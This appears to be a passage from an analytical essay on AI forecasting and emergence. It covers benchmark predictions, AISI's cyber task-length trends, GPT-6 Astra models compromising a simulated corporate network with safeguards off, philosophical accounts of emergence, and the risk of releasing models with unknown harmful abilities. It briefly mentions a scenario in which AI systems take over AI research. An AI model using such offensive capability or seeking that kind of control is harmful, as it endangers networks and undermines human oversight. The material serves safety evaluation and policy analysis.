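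This bears on the 2023 mirage paper's argument that suitable metrics make progress predictable. The Brier score had smoothed out LaMDA's jumps, but in the 2024 study it did almost nothing to restore the link with compute. A metric can therefore remove an abrupt rise without helping forecasters much. However, the 2024 study measured correlations among existing models and did not forecast anything. A weak correlation on individual questions doesn't prove that every forecast of the total would fail, since Ruan and colleagues got useful predictions with a different method.

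### Small errors on a steep curve

Abrupt changes in a score make it harder to forecast, even when the loss falls exactly as predicted. Suppose a task has a ten-token answer and a forecaster expects the model to get each token right with probability 0.85. Under the simplified formula from the re-scoring debate, exact-match accuracy should be 0.85^10, or about 20 per cent. If the probability turns out to be 0.95, accuracy will be 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent. An error of 0.10 in the per-token probability, which changes gradually, therefore becomes an error of about 40 percentage points in the accuracy that people will notice.

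Accuracy on longer answers is harder to forecast, because the formula multiplies any error in the predicted loss by the number of tokens. For a 100-token answer, a probability of 0.98 per token gives a 13 per cent chance that the whole answer is correct, while 0.99 gives 37 per cent. A precise forecast would require knowing the probability per token to three decimal places.

A small error in the predicted per-token probability causes a large error in predicted accuracy only on the steep part of the curve. Mistaking 0.5 for 0.6 on the ten-token task changes accuracy only from about 0.1 to 0.6 per cent, and a forecast of "close to zero" would be right either way. The error also looks smaller if the forecast is about when an ability will arrive instead of how accurate a model will be. The loss is 0.163 at a probability of 0.85 and 0.051 at 0.95. If doubling a model's size halves its loss on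 the task, as in the earlier table, the forecast of 20 per cent would fit a model about a third of the actual size. That is a good forecast if the question is whether the ability will arrive within the next tenfold increase in size.

A forecaster who thought the probability lay between 0.85 and 0.95 could also have given a range for accuracy, from 20 to 60 per cent. The range is wide, but a developer could use it to decide whether to prepare for the ability. An abrupt curve therefore makes it hard to forecast a score precisely near the threshold, but other forecasts remain possible. The abruptness claim supports the unpredictability claim only in this fairly limited sense.

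### Contests and panels

Most people who forecast AI have no access to a developer's series of small models. In August 2021 Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best scores on four benchmarks as of the end of June in each of the next four years. He published the first year's results in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022).

| Benchmark | What it tests | Median forecast | Result |
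|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Competition mathematics | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | Examination questions in 57 subjects | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something-Something v2 | Recognising actions in video | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | Classifying images altered to fool the model | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The forecasters did well on the two vision benchmarks and badly on the two language ones, especially MATH. In 2021 the best scores were 6.9 per cent on MATH and about 44 per cent on MMLU. A forecast of no change would have missed by about 43 points on MATH and 24 on MMLU. The professionals missed by 38 and 10, only slightly better than no change on MATH.

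The MATH result came from Minerva, a model Google announced in the last days of June 2022. If Google had announced it a week later, the forecast would probably have looked far more accurate. A forecast for a fixed date depends on when companies release their work as well as on what is technically possible, and either can cause a large error.

Forecasters did better the next year. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting: Two Years In* (2023) compared the original group's forecasts with several others, including his own from July 2022 and those of the crowd on the website Metaculus. He found that his forecasts and the Metaculus crowd's were well calibrated, while the original group had substantially underestimated progress on MMLU. In a separate tournament, AI specialists' forecasts were closer to the actual results than those of superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general questions.

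These results fit poorly with the view that nobody could have foreseen the gains, since forecasters with newer information got the 2023 scores about right while others got them wrong. The original group was not entirely to blame for its errors, because it forecast two years ahead while the Metaculus crowd could keep updating.

Experts have continued to underestimate AI abilities. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys specialists and superforecasters, reported in 2026 that its median expert had forecast a score of 14 per cent on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a collection of competition programming problems. The best model reached 33 per cent. The institute took recent benchmark results as a sign that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. One benchmark is weak evidence for that, and the median doesn't show whether some experts came close. Scores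 can also rise when testers allow more attempts or tools, even if the model is unchanged.

Other forecasters have overestimated the pace of progress. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over AI research within about two years. When the group later graded its predictions for 2025, it estimated that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 per cent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario would take about 18 months. The group was assessing its own work, but it had little reason to exaggerate its error.

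The rule that forecasters always underestimate AI therefore failed in 2025, at least for this group. Longer-range forecasts are harder to judge. Sarma and colleagues report that AI researchers' median date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between two surveys a year apart. They estimate that wording alone changes the date by ten to fifteen years. The shift shows that researchers changed their minds, but neither date's accuracy can be judged yet, because neither has arrived.

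Some statements about AI progress can't be checked against results because they rule nothing out. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in the second *International AI Safety Report* that AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. This is a sensible summary of expert opinion for a government, but it would need a probability for each outcome to be testable as a forecast.

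### The length of cyber tasks

AISI's work on hacking is a harder test, because it tracks an ability that governments worry about with a measure designed to rise gradually. AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each of a set of cyber tasks, then calculates the length of task that a model completes 80 per cent of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend too.

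AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from September 2025, a task length of 16 minutes. Over two years, that would grow to about two hours at the estimated doubling time of 8 months, or about nine hours at the estimate of 4.7 months. Both curves are smooth and have no threshold. A forecaster who correctly expects the ability to grow steadily can still be wrong about its level by a factor of four.

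Small errors become large on the steep section of the curve when an ability is scored all-or-nothing. Forecasts of steady exponential growth start with a small error that grows every month. Forecasters reduce this growing error by measuring the growth rate more precisely or looking less far ahead, and neither method depends on whether the ability appears abruptly.

Mythos Preview was a bigger surprise than the change in doubling time. The AISI suite included six tasks of eight hours or more, and the model completed all of them on every attempt. Going from 16 minutes to eight hours is a thirtyfold increase, or about 4.9 doublings, which would have taken 23 months at the February rate and 39 at the November rate. The increase took less than eight months. This comparison is rough because Sonnet 4.5 may have been a little below the fitted line and some of the long tasks have only estimated completion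 times, but no plausible correction would close a gap of more than a year.

AISI had checked whether its February estimate depended on any single model. When it left out one model at a time, the estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This tests only whether the estimate is consistent across past models, so a fit can pass the check and still mispredict the next model if the rate changes.

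AISI's researchers wrote that their fitted curve "is not a future prediction", so it would be unfair to call it a failed forecast. But they published it so that governments could prepare, and readers doing so would naturally extend the curve. AISI's tests had also become too easy to show whether Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had begun a faster trend. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and near-perfect scores on the longest tasks left the upper limit of the estimates very uncertain. To keep results comparable, AISI let models use at most 2.5 million tokens per task. Without that limit, success rates were too high to calculate a task length at all.

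Forecasters must also specify which version of a model they mean. A newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, a second simulated attack that no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's researchers said that notable jumps do not always require a new release. A forecast that was correct for the April version could have been wrong for the May version.

The trend in a related measure was steadier. METR, a non-profit, estimates the length of software tasks that models can complete. By AISI's calculation, METR's results implied that this length had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, and adding Mythos Preview shortened the doubling time only to 4 months. The two organisations use different tasks and somewhat different models, and either difference could explain the contrast. Even so, the results suggest that a forecaster's success can depend on which of several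 related skills the question is about.

### An average on trend and a test that fell

Averages over many tests have been easier to forecast than single abilities. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found performance on individual tasks can be hard to predict, while combining dozens of benchmarks gives clearer trends. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, uses a statistical model to combine scores from many benchmarks on one scale.

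Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimated, from data up to December 2025, that the best score had grown by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending that trend 13 months from GPT-5, which scored 150 in August 2025, gives 166 for September 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month, and Epoch AI's figure for it was 167. Starting from o1, which scored 142 in December 2024, gives about 168. A forecast of no change since GPT-5 would have been 17 points too low. Nobody appears to have registered the trend forecast in advance, so this is a calculation after the event, but all the numbers it needs were available months earlier.

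The agreement also depends partly on how the index is built. When a model does surprisingly well on one benchmark and poorly on another, the two results largely cancel out, so the index is a good guide to general progress but not to any single skill.

AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would crack its Zero Energy test, but GPT-6 Astra did so in five hours, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network that was meant to be its hardest test. An attacker starts with access to the network but no passwords and has to take control of the computers in the company's research division. Unlike the earlier tests, it has no deliberately planted route in.

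AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced on 1 December that both models had solved the network in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 attempts, and OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol in none. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took about 15 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took nearly 43 hours and cost $429. Extending the Epoch line would have predicted GPT-6 Astra's general ability to within a point or two, but would have given no warning that the models would solve the network.

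This is the clearest miss among the forecasts by a government body, but it has some complications. According to Help Net Security, AISI itself noted that the models ran with their safeguards off, that no human defenders responded, and that the researchers had turned off one of Windows' protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the company's outward-facing machines. AISI presumably made its forecast for a network with a correctly configured router, which would have been harder to defeat.

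The mistake can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time and the two models that succeeded still had to find their own way to the final target. The successful models ran experiments, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen any model do these things in its earlier tests. The researchers could not have fitted a trend to behaviour that nobody had seen, though they could have assigned it a probability.

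Nobody can score AISI's forecast without a stated probability. If AISI's staff had given a 10 per cent chance that a 2026 model would succeed, the Brier score would be 0.81, and they would have been unlucky or overconfident. At 40 per cent it would be 0.36, slightly worse than the 0.25 for a 50 per cent forecast. The accounts of what AISI expected also differ in precision. RFJ's *OpenAI pulvérise un test de cybersécurité ultra difficile* (2026), from a Swiss radio station, quotes the institute as expecting the test to remain difficult "for some time", which almost no result could contradict outright.

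AISI has since made a statement about the future that is equally hard to check. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as seeing "no evidence to suggest that this acceleration in cyber capabilities will slow down". In May, its researchers had written that they could not say how the pace of progress would evolve. A numerical forecast published before anyone runs the test would be more useful than either statement, such as the probability that a model released by a given date will solve the next network within a fixed budget.

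## What physicists and philosophers mean by emergence

AISI's mistaken forecast about Zero Energy is evidence for the unpredictability claim, but it does not bear directly on the emergence claim, which concerns how a whole relates to its parts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emergent Properties* describes emergence in general as combining dependence and autonomy. A tornado, for example, depends on the air and water in it, yet it holds together and crosses a landscape while individual molecules come and go. Writers disagree about how much autonomy a property must have to count as emergent, and emergent properties are hard to predict under some of their definitions and easier to predict under others.

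### Anderson on levels and symmetry

Wei and colleagues traced their definition of emergent abilities to the physicist Philip Anderson. In *More Is Different*, Anderson (1972) accepted that the same fundamental laws govern all ordinary matter, including living bodies and brains, but denied that someone who knew those laws could reconstruct everything else from them. He arranged the sciences in a hierarchy in which the objects of each science obey the laws of the one below. The hierarchy runs from particle physics up through the physics of large collections of particles, chemistry, biology and psychology to the social sciences. Anderson argued that each level needs new laws and concepts, and that finding them takes as much creativity as finding those of the level below.

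His main evidence was broken symmetry. The laws that govern a molecule are the same for left and right, so a molecule in a truly unchanging state must be symmetric too. An ammonia molecule is a pyramid with a nitrogen atom at the tip and three hydrogen atoms at the base, but this shape is not an unchanging state, because the nitrogen leaks through the base to the other side and back about 30 billion times a second. Hydrogen phosphide has the same shape and twice the weight, and it flips a tenth as often. Phosphorus trifluoride is heavier still, and nobody has observed it flipping at a measurable rate, although in theory it would flip eventually. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never flip. The sugars that living things make all spiral the same way, even though the underlying laws have no preferred direction.

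As the molecules in this series get heavier, flips get rarer without any jump, until a chemist can ignore them. How heavy a molecule must be for that depends partly on how long the chemist is prepared to wait.

Elsewhere in the essay, Anderson did write that a crystal "suddenly and unpredictably" displays a new symmetry, and that matter goes through mathematically sharp phase transitions. But he described the transitions as sharp only in the idealised limit of infinitely many particles, and used the atomic nucleus as an example of a finite system. A nucleus of three or four particles has no definite shape, and a larger one can look only approximately like a plate or an American football. He also conceded that scientists could work out the regularity of crystals in the mid-nineteenth century, partly from observation and without complicated reasoning.

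His claim about prediction therefore concerns predicting the whole from its parts, which he expected to be "all but impossible". Physicists knew every law they needed to explain superconductivity 30 years before they explained it. He expected working in the other direction, from the whole to its parts, to be fruitful. He did not use the word "emergence" or offer a test for it, but philosophers have since proposed several tests.

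### Strong and weak emergence

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a phenomenon strongly emergent if nobody could deduce the truths about it, even in principle, from truths about the lower level. He thinks consciousness is the only clear case. He argues that a colour-blind scientist who knew every physical fact about the brain still could not deduce what it is like to see red. If he is right, physics needs extra fundamental laws that connect brains to experiences. Wilson (2024), in *Precis of Metaphysical Emergence*, similarly distinguishes Strong emergence, which conflicts with the view that everything is ultimately physical, from Weak emergence, which is compatible with it.

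Strong emergence has little bearing on whether a language model can add or write software. Anyone who has the model's parameters, its input and any random numbers it uses can calculate its output by running it. The facts about the parts determine what the model will write, even if nobody understands why.

Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, found strong emergence "uncomfortably like magic" and of little use to science, and he defined a weaker kind. A state of a system is weakly emergent if simulation is the only way to derive it from the system's starting state, other outside conditions and the rules for its parts. Simulating means applying the rules step by step to see whether the state appears, so looking twice as far ahead takes about twice as much work.

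Bedau's main example is the mathematician John Conway's Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if two or three are. One pattern of five living cells, the glider, moves one cell diagonally every four steps. If nothing gets in its way, we can calculate without running the game that it will have moved 1,000 cells after 4,000 steps. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether it will grow forever is to run it. It settles down after 1,103 steps.

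Bedau argues that this isn't just a human limitation, since even a being with unlimited calculating speed would have to simulate. He admits that he knows of no proof for the R pentomino, and that the evidence for its weak emergence is empirical. For the game in general, there is a proof that no single procedure can tell, for every starting pattern, whether it will eventually settle. This follows because players can build a universal computer out of gliders and other patterns.

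Chalmers uses "weak emergence" differently, for high-level facts that are unexpected given the principles of the lower level. The glider is weakly emergent in his sense because someone who had read only the rules would probably not expect it, although its path is easy to calculate after seeing it move. In an older note attached to his paper, he calls emergence a psychological property that depends partly on what an observer finds interesting and hard to deduce. He also rejects McKenzie's test there, that the whole has properties its parts lack, because file cabinets and decks of cards pass it.

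The table compares that test with Bedau's and with the one Krakauer and colleagues favour, which is whether there is a compact description that predicts the behaviour of the whole.

| Property | Do the parts lack it? | Does deriving it take a simulation? | Does a compact description predict it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of a shuffled deck | Yes | No | No |
| Pressure of a thin gas | Yes | No | Yes |
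| Final size of the R pentomino | Yes | Apparently | None known |
| A language model's addition | Yes | Probably | Disputed |

Physicists can derive the pressure of a thin gas by averaging over its molecules, without tracking any of them individually. The gas therefore passes the compact-description test but fails Bedau's, while the R pentomino passes only Bedau's. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain combines the two tests, arguing that emergence requires both a need for simulation and large-scale states that are compressible, meaning that they can be described with much less information than a full list would take.

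A whole is harder to predict if it has to be simulated, and easier if it has a compact description. So someone who infers from "this ability is emergent" that "nobody could have forecast it" is relying on Bedau's or Chalmers's kind of emergence.

### From emergence to abruptness

The case for expecting emergent properties to appear abruptly comes from physics. An ideal crystal either has a given symmetry or lacks it, and large systems often reorganise at a definite point, as water does when it freezes. Anderson described a general theory of why such transitions are sharp. If a new ability reflects a new organisation inside a network, there is therefore some reason to look for a jump.

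Krakauer and colleagues note that nothing has to change abruptly for fluid dynamics to apply. If a small region of gas contains N molecules on average, random motion makes the actual number vary by about the square root of N. The density therefore fluctuates by about 10 per cent with 100 molecules, 1 per cent with 10,000, and one part in a million with a trillion. Density gradually becomes a better guide to the gas's behaviour, from poor at 100 molecules to excellent at a trillion, and there is no number of molecules at which it starts to work.

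The comparison between model scale and phase transitions also confuses the size of a system with the condition that triggers the transition. A physicist who freezes water keeps the amount of water fixed and lowers the temperature. Using more water makes the transition sharper, but it does not make the water freeze. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (Havlík, 2025) similarly argues that sudden changes in physics depend on critical conditions such as temperature, not on scale. Krakauer and colleagues add that temperature is a single quantity, while the "scale" of a language model stands for an enormous number of interdependent parameters, tokens or both. Combining these on one axis produces a curve that looks like a phase transition, but the curve does not show that the underlying process resembles one.

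A jump in performance doesn't imply emergence either. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of a computer program that doesn't work at all until the programmer adds the last control loop. The program then works perfectly, but nobody would call the result emergent.

### From weak emergence to unpredictability

This inference is more tempting, because Bedau's definition comes close to stating it. We seem unable to know what a system will do before it happens if the only way to find out is to run the system. Bedau mentions that some people would not count this as prediction. *Prediction* (2010) makes the problem look universal by reporting a proof that most dynamical systems are computationally irreducible, which roughly means that no calculation can reach the result faster than the system itself. "Most" here means that a randomly chosen system has this property with probability 1.

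Havlík applies the idea to neural networks. He prefers the word "realisation" to "simulation" because he thinks developers have to carry out the training to find out which abilities it will produce. If he is right, predicting a model's abilities takes as much computation as training the model.

But Bedau's definition concerns only derivations from the rules for the parts, so people can still learn from wholes that already exist. In Bedau's example, nobody can tell in general, without running the game, whether a random starting grid will soon produce a glider. But an observer can run many random grids, count how many do, and use that fraction as the probability for the next grid. Bedau calls this a "little probabilistic law" and says that observation is generally the only way to find such laws. Chalmers gives a more familiar example, taken from Douglas Hofstadter, of a computer system that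 gets overloaded at about 35 users. Nobody wrote the number 35 into the software, but an administrator who has seen the overload a few times can say when it will happen again.

Observation can even support forecasts of emergent properties in larger wholes than anyone has seen, without deriving anything from the rules. Suppose an observer finds that 10 per cent of small grids produce a glider. A grid with 20 times the area is like 20 small grids side by side, so if they hardly affect each other, the chance of at least one glider is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent.

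Bedau's second, more ambitious example is a simulated world, designed by Norman Packard, where agents search for food using inherited strategies that mutate when the agents reproduce. In early runs, each with a fixed mutation rate, populations did best when the rate was just below a critical band of about 0.1 to 1 per cent. Below the band the strategies hardly changed, and above it they became random. Bedau and his collaborators inferred that the best rate balances keeping good strategies against trying new ones. They then let each agent inherit its own mutation rate, and natural selection drove the rates down towards the band, as the hypothesis implied. When they scrambled every agent's strategy at step 333,333, making new strategies more valuable than old ones, the average rate rose and later fell again.

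Bedau calls these patterns weakly emergent because he sees no way to derive them from the agents' rules without a simulation. The researchers still predicted them from earlier runs. Bedau does not report registering the predictions beforehand, so this is weaker evidence than Howe's blind tests on induction heads.

Irreducible systems can also become predictable when the question is less detailed. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld studied one-dimensional relatives of the Game of Life. They built simpler systems that reproduced the large-scale behaviour of the originals and ignored the small-scale details. This worked even for at least one irreducible system that can act as a universal computer. *Prediction* compares such systems with the air in an office. The paths of its roughly 10²⁵ molecules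 become unpredictable after a few collisions, but nobody needs to know them to find the air pressure.

This reply is limited because Israeli and Goldenfeld's method guarantees only a smaller description, which may itself be irreducible. A coarse description is also useful only if it keeps the detail someone cares about. For example, knowing a model's average ability may be little help to a developer who wants to know whether it can break into a particular network.

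Extrapolating from earlier wholes also requires some of them to have the property. If an observer has run 1,000 small grids without seeing a glider, the chance per grid is probably below about 0.3 per cent, but it could be zero, so the forecast for a grid 1,000 times larger could be anything from 0 to 95 per cent. Forecasters who had only flat benchmark scores were in much the same position. The difficulty comes from having seen no successes, and it would be the same for a property that nobody considers emergent.

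Weak emergence therefore rules out forecasting an ability directly from the network's components. It still allows forecasts that extend a curve from smaller models, as OpenAI did to forecast GPT-4's loss.

Strongly emergent phenomena could still be predictable. Chalmers believes that laws of nature connect brain states to conscious experiences, so a duplicate of a person's brain would have the same experiences. Someone who had learned those laws from observation could predict an experience from a brain state, even though nobody could deduce the experience from physics.

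### Compact descriptions and learned knowledge

Krakauer and colleagues value a compact description because it "screens off" small-scale details, which is why engineers can design a bridge without using quantum mechanics. They say the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of the following hold:

- Adding more of the same components produces a new internal organisation with a simple description.
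- The system changes rapidly or discontinuously, as in a phase transition, and its new organisation has a new description.
- The system forms compressed representations and uses them to become more accurate or efficient.
- The system develops a small set of building blocks, a kind of internal alphabet, with which it encodes regularities.
- Abilities that the system gained on one task help it with different ones.

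Only one of the five conditions involves sudden change, and it also requires a new organisation. A jump in a benchmark score does not meet that condition by itself.

They also distinguish two kinds of system. In "knowledge-out" systems, large numbers of simple, nearly identical components produce complex behaviour. Quartz, for example, generates a voltage under pressure because of how its silicon and oxygen atoms are arranged, and nobody designed or trained the atoms to do this. "Knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, take in structure from a complicated environment. Training adjusts each parameter of a language model individually, using a vast amount of text, so the complexity of the model's behaviour may simply come from the complexity of the text.

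Knowledge-in systems can still have emergent properties. Each bird in a flock avoids crowding its neighbours, matches their direction and stays close to them, and the flock as a whole steers around obstacles. Evolution shaped the birds, but a biologist can identify both the local rules and the collective behaviour they produce. Krakauer and colleagues want the same kind of account for language models. They don't consider good performance enough to show emergence, because extensive training might have programmed the ability in, as an engineer builds arithmetic into a calculator.

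Chalmers had a similar intuition in his older note. He was reluctant to call the behaviour of a COBOL program emergent, because a programmer had supplied its complexity. He was happy to apply the word to neural networks, whose units are simple and combine in simple ways. Modern language models are hard to classify this way. Their training procedure is simple, but it produces billions of individually tuned numbers. Krakauer and colleagues are largely asking whether those numbers count as simple organisation or as a program.

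They write that very few features of language models, including sudden gains on tests, have much to do with emergence in any technical sense, and that ordinary ideas such as learning and compression describe them adequately. They are slightly inconsistent about surprise. Their definition of emergence doesn't mention it, but in their conclusions they say that claims based on jumps, or on abilities a model was not trained for, assume that the abilities are unexpected or unpredictable. That assumption would matter for the unpredictability claim, but their own test for emergence does not need it.

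### What would count as evidence inside a network

Krakauer and colleagues consider several candidates for emergence, including double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls as the network gets larger, then rises, then falls again. They reject it as evidence because linear regression, which fits a straight line or plane to data, can show the same pattern. They are more impressed by unpublished work by Guth and Ménard on image-processing networks. At the network size where the error peaked, the statistical structure of the network's weights changed from one kind of distribution to another. Krakauer and colleagues regard this as an emergent capability because a change in performance coincided with an internal reorganisation.

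Another candidate is OthelloGPT, a small transformer that researchers trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which nobody had given it. If the network uses that representation to choose moves, a few variables describing the board could stand in for many activations. Krakauer and colleagues are cautious, because other researchers concluded that it was closer to a large collection of rules of thumb, and because the evidence that the representation causes the network's choices was weak. The example does not involve scale, since the original researchers did not compare models of different sizes.

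Induction heads and grokking networks look like good candidates under the same standard, because a copying rule describes what induction heads do and a few trigonometric identities describe what grokking networks do, without mentioning particular weights. But these are small circuits or small networks. For a large model, Krakauer and colleagues cite work by Anthropic's researchers, who found massive complexity even in simple contexts and needed an enormous causal graph to describe the mechanisms faithfully. That finding is evidence against a compact description, though a better method of analysis might find one.

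### Havlík's case that the abilities are emergent

Havlík rejects the benchmark definition as firmly as Krakauer and colleagues do, but he concludes that language models' abilities are emergent. He asks the reader to imagine that developers had built only large models. No ability would then meet the 2022 definition of an emergent ability, because there would be no smaller models that lacked it, yet the large models would be exactly as they are now. He also thinks it would be unfortunate if emergence depended on how steep a curve looked.

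Havlík's own argument starts with the artificial neuron, which adds up weighted inputs and passes on a signal. Researchers understand this operation completely. A network that recognises cats does so through weights spread across many layers, and no single neuron or layer can recognise cats on its own. Havlík says there is no analytical way to get from the neurons' behaviour to the network's abilities, or back again, and he compares this with Bedau's underivability.

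Havlík supports the comparison with evidence that networks are extremely sensitive to their starting values. Summers and Dinneen (2021) found that changing one initial weight by about one part in ten billion could affect the result as much as randomly resetting all of them. Havlík likens this sensitivity to that of chaotic systems such as the weather and concludes that predicting a model's abilities before training is very difficult and probably impossible.

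Training can be sensitive to small initial differences, but that doesn't settle whether people can forecast abilities. Howe's networks all gained the same ability at roughly the same point despite different random seeds, while some of Zhao and colleagues' addition networks succeeded and others failed. Small differences can therefore matter a great deal for one ability and hardly at all for another, and researchers have to train several networks to find out which.

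Parts of Havlík's paper support a more optimistic view. He points out that physicists formulated laws relating the pressure, temperature and volume of gases before they could explain those laws in terms of molecules. He also quotes Kaplan and colleagues, who published scaling laws for language models in 2020 and suggested that these might be analogous to the ideal gas law. If the analogy holds, a scaling law describes a whole compactly and ignores most of its microscopic details. Developers use scaling laws to make forecasts, but the laws cover only the loss, and nobody has a comparable formula for most abilities.

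### The word and the facts

Like Havlík, Krakauer and colleagues treat sudden gains as inadequate evidence of emergence. Both accept that a network does things its neurons cannot, and neither claims that anyone can work out a large model's abilities from its parameters alone. Havlík thinks that is enough to call the abilities emergent, while Krakauer and colleagues also want evidence of a compact internal description, so this part of their dispute is about how to use the word "emergent".

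CSET's explainer uses the term more broadly than Havlík does, and treats emergence as the rule in deep learning. Bedau says much the same about complex systems in general, and allows that a knife's ability to slice bread might be weakly emergent with respect to its molecules. He doesn't see this as a flaw, because scientists can still look for the few weakly emergent properties that are interesting. But in this broad sense, a model's ability to spell is as emergent as its ability to find security flaws, so a developer who hears a dangerous ability called emergent would learn nothing about when it will appear or how hard it will be to notice.

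Havlík's disagreement with Lu and colleagues (2024) is also mostly about the meaning of "emergence". They concluded that supposedly emergent abilities result from in-context learning (the use of examples in the prompt) combined with memory and linguistic knowledge, and so are not truly emergent. Havlík replies that a prompt is just another pattern of inputs, and that the network as a whole still produces the answer. Both sides can accept the same experimental results, including the finding that models perform worse without examples.

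Other disagreements are factual. Havlík doubts that anyone could ever derive a network's general abilities from a detailed account of each neuron's activity. Nanda and colleagues' analysis of clock arithmetic is a counterexample, but only for a small network, and nobody has produced such an analysis for most of what a large language model can do. Researchers could also disagree about whether a given ability is general. Krakauer and colleagues cite abilities that others had called emergent but that proved fragile in later tests. A model may pass a benchmark by memorising similar examples or using a shortcut, without forming any new internal description.

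The answer probably differs from one ability to another. Krakauer and colleagues say that nobody can yet predict which tasks a model can master just by getting larger and which require its internal structure to change.

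## Which claim the argument about risky releases needs

In 2022 Ganguli and colleagues drew a practical warning from the pattern they had described. Developers can foresee the general gains from scaling well enough to keep investing, but they can't foresee everything a particular model will do, so they may release a dangerous system without knowing it. The paper presents abrupt gains, unforeseen uses and unpredictable outputs as parts of one picture. Separated into steps, the argument runs as follows:

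1. Loss falls predictably with scale, so a developer can estimate what a larger model will cost and roughly how much better it will be in general.
2. This makes the investment less risky, so developers keep building larger models and have strong reasons to release them.
3. When a developer decides to release a model, it doesn't know all of the model's abilities, and some of the unknown ones may be harmful.
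4. A developer may therefore release a dangerous system unknowingly.

Ganguli and colleagues argue that a company can spend a predictable sum for a fairly predictable return, which is unusual in research. Scientific interest and prestige add to the incentive to build large models. About a year after OpenAI announced GPT-3, companies in several countries, including China, Israel and South Korea, announced models of similar size. The timing fits this explanation, though some of these companies may have been copying OpenAI's success.

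The argument therefore relies on developers being able to predict the loss, as well as on their not knowing what abilities a model will have. If nobody could predict the loss, every large training run would be a gamble and developers would probably attempt fewer of them, though any model they did build could still have abilities they didn't know about. The danger in a single release comes from step 3, which people usually support with a mixture of the three claims. To see which claims that step depends on, we can suppose that each is false in turn and ask whether a developer could still unknowingly release a dangerous system.

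### Supposing each claim false

Even if every ability improves smoothly with scale, a developer could still miss something, as one of Ganguli and colleagues' experiments shows. They asked language models of increasing size to predict, from short descriptions, whether each of more than 7,000 defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, would reoffend. The models' accuracy rose with size and reached 63 per cent at 52 billion parameters, close to the 66 per cent achieved by COMPAS, an algorithm that scores defendants' risk of reoffending.

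The larger models were also more biased. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the largest model wrongly predicted reoffending 2.21 times as often for Black people as for white people when the description mentioned race. The ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. Above about 12 billion parameters, the models' ratio rose smoothly with size.

Nobody had trained these models to do this task, and Ganguli and colleagues think that nobody should use a language model for it. A developer who never thought of trying it would have released the models without knowing that they could do it, or how unfairly, even though the curves were smooth. The paper suggests that "such abrupt emergence" probably occurs in many other areas, but the changes in this experiment were gradual. The ability is weak, at 63 per cent accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence that abilities can go unnoticed than that this one was dangerous.

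A smooth curve helps a developer only if they are already measuring the right thing. So even if the argument about misleading metrics were correct for every ability, step 3 could still be true.

Now suppose that the emergence claim is false. Imagine that a company sells a huge table of questions and answers instead of a neural network, and that one of the table's trillion rows contains working instructions for a nerve agent. The table contains nothing beyond its individual rows, so it isn't emergent in any interesting sense. But if the company's staff have read a random thousandth of the rows, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that they have missed the instructions, so the company could easily sell the table without knowing what was in it.

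Emergence helps explain why a developer can't learn what a model will do by studying its design. But the table is just as hard to inspect, only because it is so long. Weak emergence in Bedau's sense is even less of an obstacle at release, because by then the developer has a finished model to run.

The unpredictability claim matters more. If forecasters could say before training exactly which abilities a model would have, a developer who consulted them would know what it was releasing, and step 3 would be false. But the forecast would have to be complete, and CSET points out that nobody can predict an ability they didn't think to measure. The developer would also have to pay attention to the forecast, since a company that neglects to check its system can be ignorant of something others could have predicted. Ganguli and colleagues mention Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that produced hateful language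 after the company deployed it without proper scrutiny.

Even if the unpredictability claim is true in its strongest form, and nobody could have forecast any of a model's abilities, a developer with perfect tests would still find every one of them before release, and step 3 would again be false. Failed forecasts are therefore not enough to make a release risky in the way the argument describes. The developer's tests must also have missed the ability. None of the three claims implies that they did, since all three could be true of an ability that any competent tester would quickly find.

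### Training, internal use and release

Ganguli and colleagues write mostly about deployment, but in their conclusion they also say that a model's abilities are difficult to anticipate before training. These are separate problems, because a developer makes at least three decisions about a model and has different information each time.

| Decision | What the developer can examine | Who is at risk if the decision is wrong |
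|---|---|---|
| To train the model | Earlier and smaller models | Nobody until training begins |
| To use it internally | Checkpoints or the finished model, and early test results | Staff, and any outside system the model can reach |
| To release it | The finished model, later test results and experience of internal use | Users and the public |

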